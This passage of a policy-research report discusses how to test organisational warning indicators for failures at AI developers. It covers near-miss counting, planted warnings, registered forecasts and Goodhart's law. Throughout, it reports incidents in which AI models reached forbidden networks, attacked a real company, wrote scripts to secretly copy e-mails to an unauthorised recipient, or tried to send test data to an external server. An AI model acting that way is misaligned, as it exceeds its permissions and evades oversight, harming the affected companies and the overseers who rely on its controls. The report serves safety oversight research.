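### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose researchers nevertheless found an indicator that flags 80% of the companies heading for failure (its sensitivity) and leaves 80% of the others unflagged (its specificity). If 10% of companies are heading for failure, the results for 100 companies would be as follows.

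| | Heading for failure | Not heading for failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Only 8 of the 26 alarms, or 31%, would be correct. The indicator is still informative, because a flagged company is about three times as likely to be heading for failure as the average one, and an unflagged company has a risk of less than 3%. If a second indicator of the same quality also flagged the company, the probability would rise to 64%, provided that the two indicators' errors were independent. This condition is hard to meet, because a single hiring freeze can set off alarms about vacancies, workload and testing time even at a company that is coping well.

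Researchers can work around the small number of companies by studying more frequent events, units smaller than a company, or both. Six designs look workable, though each has a serious weakness.

### Near misses as outcomes

Researchers would first define an event that takes little judgement to identify, such as a model contacting any address outside its permitted network. They would count these events in every training and test run for a quarter and divide by the number of runs. They would then check whether indicators measured at the end of the previous quarter, such as reviewers' workload, predicted this rate.

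Counting near misses can greatly reduce the number of runs a study needs. To detect a doubling of Anthropic's break-in rate, researchers would need about 1.1 million runs in each group. If near misses were 100 times as common as break-ins, about 11,000 runs would be enough. But both figures assume that runs are independent, and four of Anthropic's six runs attacked the same real company because it shared a name with a fictional target. Counting each failed control once, however many runs it affected, would be safer.

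Researchers also need to record which control failed as well as what the model did next. According to Mondaq's *Capture The Flag, Capture The Company Data*, the model in one of Anthropic's incidents stopped once it recognised that its target was real, while in another it carried on. The company had failed to notice the open internet connection in both cases, so this difference is mostly evidence about the models rather than the company.

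Public incident databases rarely contain enough detail for such a study. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used, and give investigators access to them. Its framework sorts the causes of incidents into how people built the system, the circumstances in which it operated and the agent's own errors. To study organisational structure, an investigator would have to add causes such as staffing and incentives. Aviation already uses a classification of accident causes with a separate level for organisational influences.

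The number of recorded near misses depends on how hard a company looks for them. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to copy outgoing e-mails secretly to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them (Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*). A less watchful company might never have noticed the scripts. Sometimes an outsider notices a problem before the developer does. Mehr News' *تلاش مدل هوش مصنوعی کوهر برای ارسال داده به سرور خارجی* reported that the AI company Cohere had caught Alibaba's model Qwen trying to send test data to an external server. The test environment blocked the attempt.

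Researchers can partly correct for this by planting harmless events and seeing how many the monitors catch. If one company catches 80% of them and another catches 20%, then 40 recorded near misses at the first imply about 50 real ones, while 20 at the second imply about 100. But no correction can show that near misses predict disasters. That link is plausible only where the same control has to prevent both.

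### Comparing teams inside one company

Comparing teams within the same company avoids many of the differences that spoiled the test of the nine companies, because the teams share a chief executive, a disclosure policy and much of their monitoring software. There are also far more teams than companies to compare. Developers run tens of thousands of reinforcement learning exercises at the same time, according to a Fortune article summarised in Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*.

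An auditor could list every training run planned for the next six months and record in advance how busy its reviewers are, who they report to and how long they have for testing. After the runs, a separate team would look for faults without knowing those details. The auditor would then compare runs that used similar models for similar tasks.

Managers may give the most dangerous runs to the best reviewers, and those runs could still have the most faults, just as hospitals with sicker patients may employ more nurses. The company can prevent this bias by assigning tasks to reviewers at random, within the range of workloads they already have. If overwork doubled the share of faulty tasks that reviewers missed from 20% to 40%, the study would again need 82 cases in each group, but these would be faulty tasks, which a large developer might collect in weeks, instead of company-years. A second reviewer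 should check every task before anyone uses it, so that the experiment does not put a faulty one into training.

This is the most convincing way to test indicators of workload and testing time. It cannot test indicators such as the board's veto or the chief executive's bonus, because these are the same for every team.

### Before and after a reorganisation

When company-wide arrangements change, researchers can compare the rate of near misses before and after. Anthropic's response to its incidents looks like a good opportunity to do this. As well as reassigning product engineers, it paused some tests and high-risk training, and agreed to an independent review with METR, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*.

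A fall in incidents afterwards would be hard to interpret, however. Pausing dangerous work reduces incidents whether or not the reorganisation helped. Anthropic was also improving its monitors, which could raise the number of incidents it found. Other developers' exposure to incidents was changing at the same time. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reported that laboratories were reconsidering how to test advanced models.

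Companies also tend to reorganise after an unusually bad period, which makes almost any reform look successful. If a company averages two serious incidents a quarter and reorganises after a quarter with six, it will probably have about two in the next quarter even if the reorganisation achieved nothing. The reorganisation would then appear to have cut incidents by two-thirds.

A better study would begin before the reorganisation. The company would record near misses per run for at least a year, then introduce the new arrangement in one group of teams at a time, in random order. Teams still waiting for the change would serve as a comparison group, showing how near-miss rates were changing without it. Executives may not be willing to wait that long after a public failure, so this design suits planned reforms better than emergency ones.

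### Reading old records without knowing the outcome

People who know that a company failed tend to see warnings everywhere in its records. Researchers can guard against this hindsight by hiding the outcome from whoever reads the records:

1. For each incident, they choose a matched control, meaning a team or company of similar size that was doing similar work at the time but had no known incident.
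2. They collect minutes, staffing records and alerts from the six months before the incident, for both members of the pair.
3. Someone outside the study removes names and anything that reveals what happened later.
4. Two readers separately score each set of records against a checklist fixed in advance, and say which member of each pair they think failed.
5. The researchers check how often the readers agreed with each other, and then how often they were right.

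With 20 pairs, guessing would give 15 or more correct answers only about 2% of the time. But a reader who could identify the failed member of a pair 75% of the time would have only a 62% chance of scoring that high, so a lower score would not prove that the indicators were useless.

The best controls for the 2026 break-ins would be other clients of Irregular that received the same faulty tests but spotted the open connection in time, though there may be few or none. Readers might recognise a famous company from its projects even without its name, and an apparently safe control may have had an incident that nobody found. Comparing teams within a company makes recognition less of a problem, but it doesn't help with undetected incidents.

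### Forecasts registered in advance

The naive test also went wrong because someone could choose the outcome and the rating after seeing both. Registering forecasts in advance prevents this. On 1 January, forecasters would give an independent body their probability that each developer will have a precisely defined incident by the end of the year. One set of forecasts would use the organisational indicators, and another would use only exposure, such as the number of hazardous tests each developer plans. If the first set is no more accurate than the second, the indicators add no predictive value beyond exposure.

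Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast of an incident scores 0.09 if one happens and 0.49 if none does.

Registering forecasts does not solve the problem of small samples. If half the companies have a 20% risk and half have a 40% risk, a forecaster who gives every company 30% will have an average Brier score (squared error) of 0.21. One who knows exactly which companies are weak will average 0.20, and it would take roughly 320 forecasts to distinguish that difference clearly from chance. Forecasters should therefore also predict frequent events, such as whether a serious fault will return within 90 days of its repair.

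This design is cheap, and outsiders could start immediately. But if outsiders can count only the incidents that companies disclose, the forecasters who do best may be those who are good at predicting which companies will disclose incidents.

### Planted warnings

A company can test how it handles warnings by having outside testers insert realistic false alerts, such as a fake record of a model reaching a forbidden network, at random times, including nights and weekends. The testers would record when someone sees each alert, when it reaches a person with the power to stop the work, and when that person acts. One person would know about each test and could end it before it interrupted anything important.

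Such a test would have been relevant to the weeks before the Hugging Face breach, when responders saw important warnings but work continued. It also needs less statistical inference than the other designs, because an ignored warning is itself a failure of the control. Still, 30 successful responses out of 30 would be compatible with a true failure rate of almost 10%, so a company needs to repeat the test many times before it can be confident in the control.

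Staff may learn to recognise planted warnings or start to assume that real ones are tests, especially if the planted warnings are frequent or look alike. Planted warnings also cover only problems that someone has already imagined, and many of the responders at OpenAI faced a new problem.

### Who could compel the data?

A developer could run most of these studies on itself, but it could also withhold bad results. Authorities have begun to demand records. ITWeb reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation of incidents involving its models. California sued the company in November and is one of a dozen states that have done so, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*. Lawsuits can reveal internal e-mails and minutes that no company would publish voluntarily.

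Investigators normally seek records from companies they suspect of wrongdoing. Researchers who relied on those records would have many failures to study but no controls, which is the weakness of the classic disaster studies. The US Federal Trade Commission could help because it can order companies to file reports for a general study without accusing any of them of breaking the law.

| Design | Data needed | Who could compel it |
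|---|---|---|
| Near misses | Run logs, alerts and the total number of runs | State attorneys general and courts in particular cases; regular collection would need a wider reporting law |
| Teams inside one company | Workloads, reporting lines and faults found later, for every team | The company's board; outside auditors if their contract or the law covers these records |
| Before and after | Dated staffing records and monthly near misses from at least a year before the change | The board; the EU AI Office where it needs the records to check compliance |
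| Blind reading of records | Minutes, alerts and staffing records from companies with and without incidents | Courts for companies in a lawsuit; the Federal Trade Commission for the rest |
| Registered forecasts | Agreed definitions and a reliable list of what happened | Nobody for the forecasts; state incident offices for some of the outcomes |
| Planted warnings | Permission to insert alerts, and the times of each response | The board; a regulator would probably need new inspection powers |

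Because raw logs may contain customers' data or describe security flaws, an independent body could hold the records, run the agreed analysis and publish only the results.

### When companies aim at the measure

If one of these studies succeeds and regulators adopt the indicator, companies will have a reason to improve its value by whatever means is easiest. The indicator may have predicted failure only because nobody had been trying to influence it. This problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical relationships tend to break down when governments use them to control the economy.

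Some companies will cheat, for example by closing unfinished reviews. Others will honestly improve something that is only a symptom of the underlying problem. If vacancies count against a careless company, it might fill a safety post within days with someone who has no authority.

In the earlier example, the indicator flagged eight of the ten companies heading for failure. If half of those eight learn to look good on the indicator without becoming safer, it will flag only four, while still raising 18 false alarms. The share of correct alarms falls from 31% to 18%, and the number of missed failures rises from two to six. Researchers would not see this in a study done before the indicator was adopted, so they have to repeat the validation afterwards.

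Rotating the measures makes them harder to game. A regulator could publish a list of 12 indicators and, after each quarter ends, choose four at random to audit. If a company has made only four indicators look better than they are, the chance that the regulator picks exactly those four is 1 in 495. Constant rotation would make it impossible to follow trends, so the company should keep recording all 12 and the regulator should check the same few every quarter.

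Auditors should work from the original records rather than the company's summary. They should also pair indicators that are hard to game at the same time, such as the length of the review queue and the share of wrong decisions.

Pay is more difficult. Executives have little reason to attend to safety if it doesn't affect their bonuses, but tying bonuses to one safety figure gives them a strong reason to manipulate it. A pay committee could instead base bonuses on an outside reviewer's judgement of several measures chosen after the year has ended.

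### Should anyone act before the indicators are validated?

Whether to act on a warning before it is proven depends mostly on how much delay or damage the action would cause. Acting on every warning would delay useful work, and perhaps damage the reputation of careful companies, on evidence that may turn out to be worthless. But waiting for proof would mean ignoring plausible warnings for years.

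A response to an alarm is justified if the probability that the company is heading for failure, multiplied by the harm the response would prevent in that case, exceeds its cost. If a failure would cause $5 billion of harm and extra scrutiny would prevent one failure in five, scrutinising a company heading for failure would prevent $1 billion of harm on average. Delaying a release at a cost of $200 million would then be justified if the probability of failure is above 20%, and a $2 million inspection if it is above 0.2%.

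If an indicator as good as the one in the table raised an alarm, the probability would be 31%, high enough to justify either an inspection or a delay. If the indicator proved worthless, the probability would be the 10% that applies to every company, and the inspection would still be worth its cost but the delay would not. A low probability might justify even an expensive delay if the catastrophe would do far more harm. But the same reasoning could justify delaying almost any release, so someone still has to show that the delay would prevent harm.

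If about two-thirds of the inspections that follow alarms find nothing, staff may stop taking alarms seriously, and managers may press for higher thresholds. Missed failures can also do further harm, because a board may cancel other checks when an untested indicator has a good value. A company should therefore use an unvalidated indicator only to add checks.

Short pauses are also reasonable, because they are quick to reverse if the alarm was false. Heavy fines, forced reorganisations and public labels such as "unsafe" require better evidence. If the alarm comes with a direct observation, such as a model reaching a forbidden network, staff should stop the activity without waiting for a study of the company's structure.

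Regulators can also learn from each use of an indicator if they inspect some developers it did not flag. If they inspect only flagged developers, they will learn how many alarms are false but not how many failures the indicator misses. With so few developers, a regulator could inspect all of them once a year and use the alarms to decide which ones to visit again. Inspectors should record their findings before seeing the indicator's value, so that the alarm does not influence their judgement.
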